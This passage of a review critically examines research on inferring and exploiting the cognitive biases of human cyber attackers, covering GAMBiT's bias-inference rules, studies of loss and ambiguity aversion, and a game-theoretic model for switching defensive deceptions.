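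Beltz and colleagues looked for signs of bias in how people responded to each cue, using rules that experts wrote to separate "rational" from "biased" reactions. For the fake accounts, the rules treat checking the accounts' powers first as rational and trying to use the accounts immediately as biased. For the note, they treat careful checking or the slower method as rational and using the login details at once as biased. The researchers say that these rules produced counts for every participant, but the paper doesn't report them. It reports only how many people interacted with each cue and for how long, which shows that the cues attracted attention but not why.

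Even the missing counts would be hard to interpret. Trying an account may show what it can do as quickly as checking its permissions, so using it immediately is not necessarily a mistake.

Other ReSCIND data give more direct evidence that hackers have biases. Beltz and colleagues mention an experiment that put classic tests of bias into cybersecurity problems for 111 experts. By their account, 81 per cent of the biases known from the traditional literature also appeared there, and they often measurably reduced performance. This makes it more plausible that a defender could exploit biases, but it doesn't show that the GAMBiT cues did so.

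### Inferring an attacker's biases

A defender who wanted to choose a cue for a particular attacker would first have to find out which biases he has. GAMBiT's researchers built a program that watches an attacker's actions and estimates how strongly they fit each of the five biases. For example, it expects someone prone to the sunk-cost fallacy to keep attacking a machine as long as

$$\text{expected reward}\ \ge\ -\lambda\times\text{sunk cost},$$

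where $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. At $\lambda=0$, the attacker stops once he expects to lose by continuing. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and he has already spent 10, he continues until he expects to lose more than 5. To apply this rule, the defender has to guess what the machine is worth to the attacker and how hard he thinks it will be to break into.

Some of the program's other rules treat sensible behaviour as a sign of bias. Repeating an action that has just worked, or changing course after a failure, counts towards base-rate neglect. Persisting with an action that works less often than experts expect counts towards confirmation bias. An attacker whose attempt has failed may therefore look biased whether or not he changes course. The program also scales the five probabilities to add up to 1, which rules out the possibility that an attacker has none of these biases. Beltz and colleagues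 acknowledge that their rule for availability bias will overestimate it, because it can be rational to target accounts with "admin" in their names.

The project defines loss aversion in several conflicting ways. The note with login details is based on the assumption that loss-averse attackers will take a risky shortcut to avoid losing time, while under the program's rules they are expected to avoid actions that might expose them. Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, expect them to set up many ways of keeping access to machines they have entered. Under the program's rules, this is evidence against loss aversion because it raises the risk of discovery.

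Hans and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to search the notes participants wrote during the attack for these efforts to keep access. Participants made about 14 each. In a regression, those who described themselves as more willing to take risks made fewer ($p=0.045$), but the regression as a whole was not statistically significant ($p=0.133$). The researchers report analysing 17 people, although their statistics are consistent with 19.

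Hans and colleagues use low willingness to take risks as a proxy for loss aversion, but people can dislike risk without weighing losses more heavily than gains. A questionnaire on how people react to choices framed as losses measures the bias more directly, and its results had no significant link to the attackers' behaviour. A careful attacker might also secure his access simply because he expects to need it again.

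Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, looked for links between 33 participants' answers to four psychological questionnaires and the attack techniques they used, as identified from intrusion alerts. All four questionnaires had significant links to the techniques, but the counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumes. Extra variation usually makes such a model overstate its certainty, although Kim and colleagues say it makes their tests more cautious. Dividing the test statistics by 3.64, a common rough correction, leaves significant links for only two questionnaires, those on reflective thinking and resistance to positive framing.

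The same analysis found no significant effect of the cues ($p=0.189$), with 17 people from the round without cues and 16 from the third round. Kim and colleagues interpret this as no substantial change in tactics, but warn that the sample was small. They used the model to test only whether the cues changed the total number of techniques detected, so players could have switched techniques without affecting the result. They also didn't use it to test whether the cues had more effect on people with particular questionnaire scores, which would have been a more direct test of whether the cues worked through a bias.

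Carney and colleagues argue that ambiguity aversion may describe attackers better than loss aversion. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People generally prefer to bet on the urn with known odds, whichever colour they bet on. An attacker might likewise prefer a well-known program to one a company wrote for itself.

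Carney and colleagues wrote a model that estimates the probability that an attacker is averse to ambiguity, and applied it to 1,583 observations from 29 GAMBiT participants. The average estimate was 0.21, compared with 0.44 from the project's model of loss aversion. The new model gave probabilities above 0.5 in 15 per cent of cases, and the older model never did. The comparison included no independent measure of either bias, so these figures don't show which model is right. The researchers call the work preliminary and say that a proper test would have a defender act on the model's estimates and see whether attackers respond as predicted.

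### Planning a series of deceptions

If an attacker eventually recognises each trick, the defender has to decide when to replace it. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models this decision as a game. The paper defines "cognitive arbitrage" as profiting from gaps in what people know or in how they reason, so the term covers both false beliefs and biases.

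In their game, the attacker moves through a network while the defender uses one form of deception at a time, or none. The attacker sees his own position but not which deception is active, so he keeps a probability for each possibility. The defender has an advantage while the probability he gives to the truth, $b(\theta)$, stays at or below a threshold $\eta$. Yang and Zhu call this period the "window of superiority". She can change the deception only a limited number of times and can't use the same one twice. At each stage, she compares the value of continuing with that of switching:

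$$V=\max\{V_{\text{stay}},V_{\text{switch}}\}.$$

Each value includes the rewards she can expect later, so she may save a deception for when the current one stops working.

At the planning stage, the attacker updates his beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule. Yang and Zhu then add biases for the simulated attack itself. An attacker with confirmation bias moves only part of the way from his old belief to the correct new one:

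$$b_{\text{new}}=\lambda b_{\text{old}}+(1-\lambda)b_{\text{Bayes}}.$$

An attacker with base-rate neglect considers only the latest observation and ignores what he believed before. Suppose an attacker initially gives the truth a probability of 0.2 and the only alternative 0.8. Each observation is 1.5 times as likely under the truth as under the alternative, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The table shows the probability he gives to the truth under each rule.

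| Attacker | After 1 observation | After 4 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the defender loses her advantage over the Bayesian after four observations and over the attacker with confirmation bias after seven. Base-rate neglect helps the attacker at first, because his old belief was wrong. But he never becomes more certain, and a single misleading observation of the same strength would lower his belief to 0.4. The formula makes him forget everything he has learned, like the police in Ornik and Topcu's bank example. This is more extreme than giving the base rate too little weight.

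Yang and Zhu simulated attacks on a network modelled on GAMBiT's. The defender could use no deception, a simple kind such as a misleading banner, or a more sophisticated kind such as false data paths. When the attacker had 20 stages, her expected result was a loss if she kept to one option throughout, but a gain if she switched once at the right time. They compare this to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player alternates between losing games and wins overall. It is less surprising here, because the defender earns her stage rewards only while the attacker fails to recognise the current deception, and a switch gives him something new to work out.

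Over 200 runs of ten stages each, the defender did best against an attacker with base-rate neglect, second best against one with confirmation bias and worst against a Bayesian attacker. The GAMBiT experiments inspired the form of the attackers' movement probabilities, but Yang and Zhu chose the values themselves and did not test the strategy on people. Switching also helps the defender against a Bayesian attacker, so its benefit doesn't depend on bias.
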